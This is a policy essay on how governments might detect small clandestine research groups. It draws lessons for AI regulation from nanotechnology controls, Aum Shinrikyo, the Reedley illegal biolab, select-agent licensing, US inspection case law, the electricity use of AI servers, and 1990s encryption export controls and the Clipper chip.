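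*Unbounding the Future* (1991), by the engineer K. Eric Drexler and two co-authors, proposes controls meant to give researchers less reason to work in secret. It divides nanomachines into experimental devices and approved products. Anyone could experiment without permission, but only inside a sealed laboratory. Devices that passed inspection would become approved products, which special-purpose machines that could not copy themselves would make cheaply for the public.

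The sealed laboratory would be microscopic. To a machine a thousandth of a millimetre across, a wall one centimetre thick is like a wall kilometres thick to a person. A spark of static electricity could destroy everything inside the laboratory. A researcher in Texas could run experiments in a laboratory in Maine. The operator in Maine would keep the work confidential but guarantee to the authorities that only information came out.

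Drexler and his co-authors assumed that legal experiments would be cheap and convenient, so few people would bother with illegal ones. They warned that very tight rules would encourage underground work and disrespect for the law. The arrangement resembles the secure system that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data, except that nobody checks the results before they leave. This is a serious weakness, because someone could perfect a weapon design in a sealed laboratory, take the design out, and build the weapon with an assembler elsewhere. Drexler and his co-authors accepted that somebody would eventually evade the rules, and they treated regulation as a way to gain time to build defences.

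### The argument over relinquishment

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought such defences would come too late or be as dangerous as the threat. In a magazine essay in April 2000 he called for "relinquishment", meaning giving up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He feared that these technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, would let individuals or small groups do great harm with knowledge alone.

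This makes the danger greater, but it also makes relinquishment harder to enforce, as Joy recognized. He wrote that checking compliance would take a system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as buildings. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He hoped that scientists would adopt a code of conduct and report colleagues who broke it.

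The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that these developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. But in 2005 the two men jointly condemned the online publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus and called for international agreements to limit such publications.

The law professor Glenn Reynolds replied at greater length in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), giving four reasons why a ban would fail.

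- **Definition.** A ban on building assemblers would leave out a great deal of research that people could readily turn into assemblers. A broader ban would cover precision chip manufacturing and much of biotechnology.
- **Concealment.** Researchers used computers and microscopes that were inexpensive and often homemade. There was no enrichment plant, unusual chemical or odd organism for an investigator to look for.
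- **Bureaucracy.** Scientists whose work came near the banned area would need approval in advance, which would slow them down without stopping anyone who worked in secret.
- **Perfection.** If a ban stopped 99.999% of the research but missed a few projects run by hostile states, those states would have a powerful technology to themselves.

Reynolds concluded that a narrow ban would only drive the final stages of the work underground. Nobody can test this directly, because no government imposed such a ban, but his own history of biotechnology gives some evidence against it. In 1974 leading scientists called for a pause in certain genetic experiments that might create deadly bacteria or viruses. Researchers generally observed it until they met the following year to agree on detailed guidelines. A ban would also take away grants, jobs and publications, so most scientists would probably change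 subjects rather than work in secret. But the pause was short, voluntary and came from a small community whose members knew one another, so it is weak evidence of how a determined group that doesn't want a career in science would respond to a ban.

The argument that controls must be perfect applies mainly to states, and it assumes that whoever develops the technology first gains a decisive advantage. Four people in a flat could do serious harm without gaining that advantage, and a law that stopped most such groups would still be useful.

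Reynolds also concedes that telltale equipment will appear once the technology is advanced enough. He says a ban would no longer be credible by then, but he does not really explain why. If the research is easy to hide while harmless and becomes conspicuous as it gets dangerous, inspectors are in a fairly good position. AI, by contrast, has tended to become easier to hide as it moves from enormous data centres to small machines.

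Reynolds wanted light regulation instead of a ban, modelled on biotechnology, where many companies follow the government's research guidelines even when they don't have to. He thought shared professional standards would turn many ordinary researchers into informal regulators, who would notice misconduct that officials would miss. That works in a university department, but a group that has cut itself off from the profession has no colleagues outside the group to notice what it is doing.

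He also describes a case under the US Atomic Energy Act, which classified certain information about nuclear weapons from the moment anyone thought of it. In late 1953 a prominent scientist who had left the weapons programme wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission that he had been doing calculations in his own laboratory, and asked for a secure safe to keep them in. The letter caused turmoil because he had no security clearance, could not get one, and had therefore broken the law by producing his own results. The law was about as strict as a law on research can be, but the Commission learned of the calculations from the scientist himself.

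James Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, took Joy's fears more seriously than Reynolds did but also thought relinquishment would not work. Joy had praised the American decision to give up biological weapons as a model. Hughes pointed out that the Soviet Union and several other countries secretly expanded their biological weapons programmes after signing the treaty that banned them. He added that a complete ban would prevent research into defences.

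Hughes agreed with Reynolds that dangerous research could take place in very small facilities, and he thought this had made even unannounced inspections "irrelevant". But he drew the opposite conclusion, that the world needed stronger international agencies and highly automated global surveillance, backed by sanctions and, as a last resort, military force. One of his examples was a proposal to use satellites to detect the heat given off by runaway nanomachines. Such a system would detect an accident or attack already under way, but not the laboratory preparing one.

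By then the fear of runaway machines had weakened. Reynolds and Hughes both cite a 2000 technical study by Robert Freitas. Reynolds concludes from it that such a disaster would be virtually impossible by accident and quite difficult to cause on purpose. Hughes reports that the machines would probably starve, overheat or spread slowly enough for people to respond.

### Asking companies to come forward

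Regulators faced a more immediate problem with nanomaterials, because companies were already selling them. In January 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started a voluntary reporting programme. It asked companies that made, imported, processed or used nanomaterials to send in what they already knew about them, and also invited researchers to take part.

While planning the programme, EPA had estimated that 180 companies would take part and send 240 submissions over three years. It started from a survey suggesting that about 600 companies made or used nanomaterials, of which 80% had fewer than 20 employees. It guessed that half of the 120 larger companies and a quarter of the 480 small ones would take part. It expected each submission to take about 153 hours and cost the company about $8,000. The survey's figure of 600 covered the whole world, so the forecast was probably too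 high for an American programme.

EPA officials contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and spoke at over 30 meetings. According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), 16 companies and associations had replied by the July deadline. By early December, 29 had replied, or 16% of the number forecast, and they had reported 123 materials. Only four companies agreed to help develop new safety data. Britain had started a similar scheme in 2006 and received 11 submissions in just over two years, including two from academia.

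To find out what was missing, EPA compared the reports with a database of nanomaterials for sale and an inventory of consumer products advertised as containing them. It concluded that companies had not reported about 90% of the nanomaterials probably on the market. Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) emphasised this figure. EPA regarded the programme as a success so far because it had learned a good deal about the materials that companies did report, but it began to consider making reporting compulsory.

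The comparison worked because companies advertise what they sell. A laboratory that makes a material for its own use appears in neither database, so EPA could not estimate how many such laboratories it had missed.

### Making reports compulsory

The city of Berkeley, California, had required reports since December 2006, when it added manufactured nanoparticles to its law on hazardous materials. Businesses had to disclose which particles they held, what they knew about the health risks and how they handled the particles safely. The city set no minimum quantity, so the rule covered even a small private laboratory. The rule did not apply to the University of California or Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which did most of the nanotechnology research in Berkeley, because a city has no authority over state and federal institutions.

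France introduced a national register in 2013. Anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year must declare it. This includes research laboratories, though they can file a simpler declaration if they do not put the material on the market. The register received about 3,400 declarations in its first year, far more than the voluntary schemes had attracted. But many laboratory experiments use much less than 100 grams, and a group that works with only a few grams a year does not have to declare them.

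The United States followed with a compulsory rule in 2017. Companies must report each new form of a nanomaterial once, normally 135 days before they start to make or process it. The rule exempts some small manufacturers, as well as small quantities made only for research, so a person making a few grams for research in a private laboratory has no duty to tell EPA.

EPA had expected about 285 reports a year. EPA's *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)*, a 2024 review of the paperwork, counted 27 reports in three years, or nine a year, and 37 companies that had reported since 2017. Each report cost roughly $7,700 and took about 107 hours. For a company with fewer than 20 employees, that means nearly three weeks of one person's time.

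The low number does not prove that companies are breaking the law, because the original forecast may have been far too high and some companies are exempt. Others had already told EPA about their materials under an older law, which requires companies to notify the agency before they sell a new chemical. EPA (2017) counted more than 180 nanomaterials reported this way since 2005, and the total had passed 275 by 2024. The older law thus brought in about 13 a year, somewhat more than the new rule did.

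These figures cannot show how many companies should have reported but didn't. EPA lowered its forecast to nine a year and described the change as a correction to its method. The review does not mention any search for missing reports.

### What registration reveals about a small laboratory

Officials can use a register to find out where a law-abiding laboratory is, what it makes and whom to contact. EPA's form also covers uses, quantities, protective equipment and waste, information that would help a fire brigade or a doctor treating an injured worker. It would be less helpful to investigators looking for a weapon, because a person with a harmful purpose could report a harmless one, and EPA asks only for what the company knows or can reasonably find out.

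Registration can still help with enforcement. The voluntary programme led EPA to several companies that had failed to file legally required notices about carbon nanotubes and similar materials. If failure to register is also an offence, an official who finds an unregistered laboratory can act without first proving what the research was for. But creating this offence does not help officials find the laboratory, and the advantage disappears if the law exempts small research quantities, as the American rule does.

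The reporting schemes intrude fairly little on privacy. Companies can mark trade secrets as confidential, and nobody has to monitor what individual employees read or say. A register without exemptions would intrude more, because every student who made a gram of silver particles would have to fill in a form or rely on a university to file it. EPA spends only about 236 hours a year on its compulsory scheme, but it receives very few reports. It would need many more staff if all the laboratories reported.

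### Whether the equipment would give a laboratory away

None of these registers would detect the work that worried Forrest and Joy. By the early 1990s, IBM researchers had spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, which together weigh less than 10^-20 grams, far below the French threshold of 100 grams.

Officials would have to look for the equipment instead. The usual instrument is a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a very sharp needle just above a surface and measures the tiny electric current between them. The needle can also push or drag single atoms. As Reynolds said, people do build simple versions themselves, and one would fit on a table in a spare room.

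But seeing atoms is much easier than positioning them. The IBM team worked in a vacuum chamber cooled with liquid helium to within a few degrees of absolute zero, because the xenon atoms would otherwise have drifted away. Anyone doing this at home would need vacuum pumps, regular helium deliveries and protection from vibration. The suppliers would have records of the customer, as chip sellers do, and would probably wonder about a delivery to a private house. Reynolds's argument about concealment therefore holds better for a first experiment than for a serious attempt to build something.

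A rented unit on an industrial estate would attract less attention. Physics and chemistry departments buy the same equipment for ordinary research, so a supplier's records would show that someone was studying surfaces but not that they hoped to build an assembler. A licence for the microscopes would mainly burden those departments. It would also miss anyone who took another route, such as designing self-assembling proteins, which Forrest listed as an alternative in 1989.

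## Two hidden laboratories: Aum Shinrikyo and Reedley

People who want to hide a laboratory do not register it, so officials have to find out about it another way. The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo made nerve gas in the 1990s while the police had growing reason to search its buildings. In Reedley, a farming town in California, a businessman kept thousands of vials of biological material in a warehouse that no agency was required to visit.

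### What people knew about Aum

Shoko Asahara founded Aum as a yoga school in 1984, and Tokyo's government recognised it as a religious corporation in 1989. That November Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for the families of members, disappeared with his wife and baby son. Somebody had dropped an Aum badge in their home, but the police decided they had too little evidence to arrest anyone. They took almost six years to establish that Aum members had murdered the family.

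In the summer of 1993, neighbours complained of a foul smell from an Aum building in Tokyo. Members refused to let officials inside, so the officials checked the outside and found no obvious danger. Years later, scientists tested a stored sample and learned that the smell had come from a failed biological attack.

In June 1994, Aum Shinrikyo members released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto. The attack killed seven people and injured 591, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). The police first suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, a resident who had called for help and whose wife was in a coma. They searched his house and found ordinary chemicals. Newspapers treated him as the culprit for months.

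The evidence against Aum was better. In November 1994, tests on soil from near its compound in the village of Kamikuishiki found residue from making sarin, and a national newspaper reported this on New Year's Day. Lawyers had already told the police about drugs and violence inside the movement. Members had also attacked a journalist and the head of a victims' group with poison.

The police planned to search Aum's buildings on 22 March 1995. Two days earlier, members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 14 people and injuring more than 6,000. In Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’*, Takashi Kakimi, then head of the national police agency's criminal affairs bureau, blames "indecision". He says the police could have searched before finishing their investigation, because they already suspected Aum had sarin.

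### Why the search came late

Aum's religious status made the police cautious. Japanese governments had persecuted religious movements before 1945, and the post-war constitution was meant to prevent a repeat. The Los Angeles Times describes Aum as hiding behind a "religious mantle" while neighbours, parents and former members complained.

There were more ordinary reasons too. Aum had committed crimes in several prefectures, each with its own police force. The Tokyo police got a strong case of their own only on 28 February 1995, when Aum members kidnapped the manager of a notary's office in the capital. The police received military protective clothing only in the week before the attack. Japan also had no specific law against making sarin until April 1995. It is hard to say which reason mattered most, but Kakimi's account suggests that the police could have obtained a warrant and were waiting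 for a stronger case.

The delay gave Aum time to act. Its leaders expected a raid, and Japanese courts later found that they had attacked the subway to disrupt the investigation.

American agencies, by contrast, did not know that the group existed. Reader (2012) recounts in *Globally Aum* that an FBI official told him the movement had been "completely off the radar screen". After the attack, US senators called for closer monitoring of dangerous groups, and the government spent heavily on preparing for chemical and biological terrorism. A minority of specialists thought this spending wasteful, and two former White House officials later argued that it had left the country less prepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001.

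### What Aum's money bought

Aum reportedly had more than $1 billion in assets. It bought ingredients through shell companies and built a chemical weapons plant inside a supposed shrine. Its biological weapons programme still failed, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, which discusses a study based on interviews with members. A small group with little money would probably do no better at producing weapons that need a factory.

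But Aum's wealth also made it conspicuous. It bought land, moved in hundreds of followers and quarrelled with the neighbours. One village agreed to pay the group 920 million yen to leave. A group that spends a few thousand dollars on AI experiments would probably be harder to notice, because it does not need a compound.

Aum's difficulties are also less reassuring about software. A program for breaking into computers needs no factory, and its author can write and test it on the same computer.

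### The law for watching Aum's successors

Aum's members regrouped after the arrests. In January 1997 Japan's Public Security Examination Commission, which rules on measures against dangerous organisations, refused to dissolve the movement under an older anti-subversion law, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Security Examination Commission*. In 1999 Parliament passed a narrower law that applies only to organisations whose members have committed indiscriminate mass murder as part of the group's activities. 日本時事新聞's *公安調査庁、オウム真理教の観察処分の更新を請求 9回目 報告事項に金品受け取りの仕組みを追加* (2026) describes the procedure under this law.

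1. The Public Security Intelligence Agency consults the police and asks the commission to put the group under surveillance.
2. The commission considers the evidence and the group's reply. It can approve up to three years of surveillance if, for example, the person behind the killings still influences the group.
3. The group must report its members, property and other details to the agency every three months.
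4. Officials may enter and inspect the group's premises, and anyone who obstructs them can face punishment.
5. Before the period ends, the agency can ask for a renewal on the same grounds.

The commission first approved surveillance in January 2000 and has renewed it eight times. On 2 November 2026, the agency asked for a ninth renewal, because the current period ends on 31 January 2027. It also wants the successor groups to report how they collect money. The largest, Aleph, is also under a stricter six-month order that bars it from using certain buildings or accepting gifts.

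Officials carried out 106 inspections between the January 2024 renewal and the end of October 2026. On 27 October, nine officials spent more than seven hours in an Aleph building in Yokohama and found pictures of Asahara and recordings or texts of his sermons. It was their 27th visit to the building. Members often refuse to cooperate. In 2021, they ignored inspectors' questions or said they would not answer, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice.

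The successor groups have not carried out another mass attack. The inspections may have helped, but so may the imprisonment or execution of the people who planned the earlier attacks.

Critics object that the surveillance violates religious freedom. The commission answered that the restrictions were necessary and reasonable, according to The Japan Times' *Aum must prove itself harmless* (2003). Reader argues in *Tokyo subway attack responses 'eroded freedoms'* (2012) that the reaction to Aum damaged religious freedom in Japan, and that the public obsession with brainwashing could encourage more extremism. Some towns refused to register followers as residents until courts told them to obey the law.

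The surveillance has also proved very hard to end. Japan executed Asahara in 2018, but the Public Security Examination Commission's *談話* (2021) gives his continuing influence as a reason for renewing the surveillance. Hikari no Wa, a smaller successor group that says it has rejected him, persuaded a Tokyo court to cancel its surveillance in 2017, but a higher court reversed the decision two years later.

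Another dispute is over who counts as a member. In March 2025 officials tried to inspect the flat where Asahara's widow and second son lived, but the widow refused. The police then searched it and found tens of millions of yen in cash. The government calls the son Aleph's real leader. He says he has never belonged to the group and is suing the government for 3 million yen, according to Jiji Press' *Ex-Aum Leader’s 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt* (2026).

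The law lets officials inspect a group without suspecting a new crime, but only if the group has committed a crime in the past. Because the law covers only a few small groups, it leaves almost everyone else in Japan alone, but it also cannot help officials find a group that has not yet killed anyone.

### The garden hose in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, who enforced building rules for the city of Reedley, noticed a green garden hose coming out of a hole in a warehouse wall. The building had supposedly stood empty for more than a decade. According to *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a congressional report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, Harper knocked, showed her badge and asked to come in, and inside she found women in white coats, laboratory equipment, freezers, vials with labels such as "HIV" and about 1,000 mice.

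Harper told the county and the FBI. About two months later, according to local officials, the FBI said it had closed its investigation because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the property. When Harper returned, padlocks blocked most of the building. The city then obtained an inspection warrant and went through the warehouse on 16 March 2023.

Officials eventually counted 32 refrigerators and freezers, some failing because improvised wiring could not supply enough power. They found thousands of vials, many unlabeled or labeled in code. A worker said the mice had been genetically engineered to catch and carry the virus that causes COVID-19.

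Local officials then asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, for help. They say the CDC refused to talk to them and sometimes hung up during calls. The CDC sent a team in May after the local congressman, Jim Costa, intervened. The team used the labels to list at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including those that cause tuberculosis and malaria. The team did not test any samples, even after local officials offered to pay.

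The CDC explained in an email that most of the material it could identify fell outside its authority or posed no serious public health threat. This does not explain why it ignored the vials it could not identify. Workers later reported a freezer labelled "Ebola", but they had no photograph of the label, and the city had destroyed the contents by the time the CDC replied, so they can no longer be identified.

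Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese citizen wanted in Canada, ran the laboratory under a false name. The committee, which investigates threats from the Chinese government, stresses his links to Chinese state companies and unexplained payments from Chinese banks. But even the committee found that the labelled pathogens, apart from Ebola, did not fit a biological weapons programme. KVPR's *Reedley city leaders defend months-long investigation into illegal medical lab* (2023) reports that Reedley's city manager dismissed claims that the laboratory had been altering viruses to release on the public. The FBI later said that nobody could identify the pathogens any longer and that they posed no threat to the community, according to World Journal's *非製造生化武器 加州恐怖實驗室中國負責人被定這罪*.

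Zhu's company sold faulty COVID-19 tests, and a customer's lawsuit led to a court-ordered inspection of its earlier premises in Fresno in 2022. Zhu then moved to Reedley and changed the company's name. KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty* says that he hired inexperienced people who "would not ask any questions". Several employees testified that they knew the work was wrong but were afraid of Zhu or of losing their jobs.

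In May 2026 a jury convicted the Reedley lab's operator of fraud, distributing substandard medical devices and lying to the Food and Drug Administration, as the Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted* (2026) reported. None of the 12 counts was for keeping pathogens. His lawyers have asked for a new trial, and the court set sentencing for 14 December, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

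### Why nobody had to visit

American rules on dangerous biological research mostly cover people who take federal money or work with pathogens on a short federal list. Zhu paid for his own laboratory, and the agents the CDC identified from the labels were not on the list. Local health departments also had no authority over privately funded laboratories.

Zhu could therefore buy pathogens from respected American suppliers without a licence. The committee found no sign that anyone had vetted his purchases. By contrast, customers must show photo identification to buy certain cold medicines, because criminals can turn them into methamphetamine. Some companies check orders for synthetic DNA, but those checks do not help when a supplier sells the whole organism.

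Fresno County responded in late 2023 with an ordinance requiring annual inspections of private laboratories that handle infectious materials. It exempts hospitals, clinics and commercial diagnostic laboratories, which already have federal oversight. Cities can also ask the county to make unannounced visits, according to KVPR's *A small California city brought down an illegal biolab*. A county supervisor said unregulated laboratories would now "think twice about coming to Fresno County", though some may go to another county instead.

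At the end of January 2026, investigators raided a house in Las Vegas and found another suspected laboratory. A company linked to Zhu owned the house, though his lawyer says he had nothing to do with any laboratory there. Reedley's city manager said that anyone searching public records could have made the connection, according to the Fresno Bee's *A biolab was found in Vegas* (2026). Investigators learned of the laboratory from someone who worked at the house. By then Zhu had been in custody for more than two years, and officials had missed the second site even though they knew his alias and the names of his companies.

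Costa has introduced H.R. 5747, a bill to strengthen federal oversight of high-containment laboratories and help officials shut down illegal ones. Another bill, H.R. 3099, would train and equip local emergency workers and police to recognise health threats. Both bills were still in a subcommittee in February 2026. Reedley spent $350,000 on the clean-up, recovered the money through an old city ordinance, and fought a $30 million lawsuit over the materials it destroyed.

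### Licences for listed pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program's list did not cover Zhu's labelled vials. The program began after a 1995 case in which Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by post. The supplier became suspicious when he telephoned to complain about slow delivery. Possessing the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over the order. Congress at first regulated only transfers of dangerous agents, then extended the rules to possession after someone posted anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001.

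*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) examines the programme as a possible model for AI regulation. A laboratory must register before it handles a listed pathogen or toxin, and the FBI checks the people involved. Inspectors visit before work starts and at each three-year renewal, and they also make unannounced visits. Some experiments, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to drugs, need separate approval.

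About 300 organisations were registered in 2016, and by then the programme had suspended or revoked the permission of about ten. By late 2021 it had also prevented about ten hazardous experiments. Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that the programme has probably reduced risk. Their evidence is reasonable but partly comes from interviews with three former officials who had worked as its inspectors and may be inclined to think well of it. The figures also exclude laboratories that never applied.

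The programme's main weakness is that it relies on a list of pathogens already known to be dangerous, so it misses new ones that a scientist might engineer. Canada has a list too, but also requires a licence for potentially dangerous work on unlisted pathogens. That covers more research, but officials must judge the risks of organisms that do not exist yet, and even experts disagree about such risks.

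Registered scientists have to write security, safety and emergency plans, and wait for approval before adding a new agent. Some researchers argue that the rules have slowed work on defences against biological attack, but Anderson-Samways and Acharya found the evidence limited and mixed. The rules burden a few hundred organisations, but not unregulated laboratories working on milder organisms.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya think AI regulators could similarly license research, but only the riskiest kinds. They warn that inspections would require AI experts, whom governments have struggled to hire. A list would also be harder to enforce in AI because anyone can download an open-weight model, while a scientist who wants a listed pathogen normally has to get a sample from somebody.

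### Inspection without suspicion in US law

The people inside the warehouse let Harper in the first time. In March she had an inspection warrant, which is easier to get than a criminal search warrant. The rules come from Supreme Court decisions on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches.

In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the court ruled that a San Francisco tenant could refuse to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant, but it also made such warrants easier to obtain. Inspectors do not need evidence about a particular home if they follow reasonable standards for choosing which homes to visit, such as the age of the buildings or the time since the last inspection. The court applied the same approach to business premises in another case that day.

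In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical company had turned away a workplace safety inspector. The court again required a warrant, but said that an inspector could get one by showing that the company had been chosen under a general, neutral plan.

Closely regulated industries are an exception to the warrant requirement. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the court allowed police to inspect a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant. Such inspections are legal only if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry and needs warrantless inspections to enforce the rules. The law must also give owners notice of inspections and limit what inspectors can do.

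In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the court refused to extend the exception to hotels. It struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, because the rule gave them no chance to have a neutral official review the demand before facing punishment. The court said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

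No American law yet provides for routine inspections of AI experiments in homes or small offices. These cases suggest what inspectors would need if Congress passed one.

| Place | What inspectors would probably need |
|---|---|
| A home with its own server | Consent, or a warrant based on a neutral plan for choosing homes |
| A small office | The same, though people expect less privacy there |
| A cloud company's customer records | A demand that the company can challenge before it has to comply |
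| A licensed AI company | Perhaps no warrant, if courts accept AI as a closely regulated industry |

A court might well be stricter about homes than the first row suggests. The judges in *Camara* accepted general housing inspections partly because they were neither personal nor aimed at finding evidence of crime. An inspector who wanted to know what a server was training would have to look through its files, which might include the owner's letters and medical records. The Supreme Court recognised this problem in 2014, when it ruled that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone.

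Random inspections would also find very little. The United States has nearly 150 million homes. If 100 of them contained a dangerous project and inspectors visited a million homes at random each year, they would find fewer than one project a year on average.

Inspections can also give owners advance warning, because an owner can refuse entry until the inspector returns with a warrant, although inspectors can sometimes get one before the first visit. In Reedley, more than three months passed between the first visit and the warrant, and Zhu still could not remove tonnes of equipment and dozens of freezers. A person with a server can copy the files elsewhere and erase the disks in an afternoon.

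### What would give away eight chips

Harper could see the hose from outside, and it broke a rule, so she had a reason to knock before she knew anything about the laboratory. A group that rents its chips has no such visible violation on its premises, though one that owns them produces heat and noise and uses a lot of electricity.

An eight-chip machine drawing 10.2 kilowatts would use about 890 kilowatt-hours in an 87-hour experiment, roughly what an average American home uses in a month. On a household's bill, a single experiment would look like heavy air-conditioning use during a heatwave. A machine running all year would use about 89,000 kilowatt-hours, which an electricity company could easily notice. But an electric car charger can draw as much power, so the company would have to look for a constant load.

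Police have long used electricity records to look for indoor cannabis farms, which need powerful lamps. In May 2021 officers in the English West Midlands raided an industrial unit that they suspected was a cannabis farm. They had reports of visitors at all hours, and a police drone had detected a lot of heat. They found about 100 computers mining bitcoin, with an illegal connection to the electricity supply. The same signs could lead police to a hidden AI project, but also to bitcoin miners, cannabis growers and people with heated swimming pools.

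American police would face legal limits too. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that they needed a warrant to point a heat camera at a home from the street. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that a city was also conducting a search when it collected household electricity readings every 15 minutes. The court allowed the readings because the city used them to run its electricity supply, but warned that it might rule differently if the police had easy access to them.

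The wiring is the closest equivalent to the hose. An ordinary American wall socket cannot supply 10 kilowatts, so the owner would need new circuits, which usually require a permit. The fans are also loud enough for a neighbour in a block of flats to complain. Either the wiring or the noise could bring a city inspector to the door with a lawful reason to enter, as the hose did in Reedley.

The inspector would then see much less than Harper did. A vial labelled "HIV" would alarm anyone, but a server looks the same whether it is designing a weapon or translating novels. Even a real laboratory can mislead officials. In 2004 Steve Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo, called emergency services because his wife had died in her sleep. The police noticed the equipment he used for art about biotechnology, and federal agents sealed off the house. His bacteria were harmless, but prosecutors charged him with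 fraud over how he had obtained them, and it took him four years to get the case dismissed.

Other people are more likely than equipment to give a group away. A customer's lawsuit exposed Zhu's premises in Fresno, and a worker reported the house in Las Vegas. Aum's neighbours and former members had complained for years. Four friends who have no customers or staff and pay their electricity bill would be less likely to be reported. An electrical inspector who found their server could order them to fix the wiring, but would have no reason to ask what AI model they were training.

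## Encryption software and the licensing of published code

An inspector can learn little from a server about what it is for, so a government may try to control the software before anyone runs it. The United States tried this in the 1990s with encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. One programmer could write an encryption program at home and distribute it worldwide over the internet.

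### Why encryption counted as a munition

Until the 1970s the most advanced encryption was used mostly by soldiers, diplomats and spies, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The US government kept it on the Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles. Americans could write, sell and use any encryption they liked at home, but they needed a licence from the State Department to send it abroad.

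The National Research Council found that officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, because it would stop American intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages. It found that they also wanted to know what companies were developing, and licence applicants had to tell them.

The licence was demanding:

- It covered a particular product, a particular foreign recipient and a stated set of uses.
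- The exporter had to write those limits into the sales contract and take reasonable steps to enforce them.
- Officials could take as long as they needed, and could refuse on grounds as general as the national interest.
- Courts could not review the decision.

Mass-market software with 40-bit keys was exempt from these requirements. A 40-bit key has 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible values, and a computer testing a million a second could try them all in 13 days. The same computer would need about 2,300 years for a 56-bit key. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history based partly on interviews, explains that companies often made only the weaker version and sold it in the United States as well. The export rule therefore weakened Americans' security too.

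The rules were also hard to apply to software because people could print it. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked to export a disk containing programs from a textbook, *Applied Cryptography*, which had already sold more than 1,500 copies overseas. The State Department classified the disk as a defence article, although a foreign reader could have typed the programs in from the book. Karn sued, and a judge dismissed the case as a political question.

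### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

In June 1991 the software engineer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Somebody posted it on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and copies soon spread around the world. US Customs opened a criminal investigation in 1993. That October, Zimmermann asked a House subcommittee to change the export rules (*Testimony of Philip Zimmermann*, 1993).

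The investigation ended in January 1996, when the US attorney in northern California announced that he would not prosecute anyone and declined to explain why. Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois (1996), suggested in *News Release* that Zimmermann might not have broken the law. He also suggested that prosecutors might have feared a ruling that posting software on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. Dubois warned other programmers that exporting encryption was still illegal.

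The authorities had a named suspect and a published program, but they could not get the copies back. They kept Zimmermann under threat of prosecution for three years, during which he had the help of volunteer lawyers and a defence fund. Someone who wrote the same program and kept it secret would have faced no risk under the export rules.

American intelligence officials do not seem to have worried much about lone programmers. Stewart Baker, the top lawyer at the National Security Agency (NSA) from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that the agency would gladly have let individuals and tiny firms write encryption software if every larger company had stayed out. It expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit. PGP was also too difficult for most people to use.

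By that standard the controls had some success. Blaze, a researcher at the telephone company AT&T at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the threat of prosecution was enough to discourage the industry from building strong encryption into its products. But the NSA was trying to prevent mass adoption, so it could ignore a few hobbyists, which a government cannot do if it fears a single group with a dangerous AI tool.

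### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called key escrow. Companies could export strong encryption if it came in Clipper, a government-designed chip to which the police could obtain a key. *Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning and Smid, describes how it worked.

1. Each chip received a serial number and a permanent key of its own. A computer split the key into two parts, and two federal agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a division of the Treasury, stored one part each.
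2. When two people made a call, their devices agreed on a temporary key to encrypt it. Each chip locked a copy of the temporary key with its permanent key and sent the locked copy along with the call.
3. Police with legal authority for a wiretap recorded the call and extracted the chip's serial number.
4. They showed both agencies proof of their authority and received the two parts of the permanent key. With that key they could unlock the temporary key and listen to the call.
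5. They had to erase the permanent key when their authority to listen ran out.

Splitting the key protected against a dishonest official at either agency. Suppose the key is 1011 (real Clipper keys had 80 bits) and the first part is a random string, 0110. The second part is then 1101, because the key has a 1 wherever the two parts differ and a 0 wherever they match. Someone with only one part learns nothing about the key from it.

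In principle, this was a careful way to limit surveillance to people under investigation. Denning and Smid had reason to present it favourably, since Smid managed the programme and Denning had reviewed it for the government. Users still had to trust the government with keys to all their calls, including future ones. More than 50,000 people responded to a petition against the chip, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

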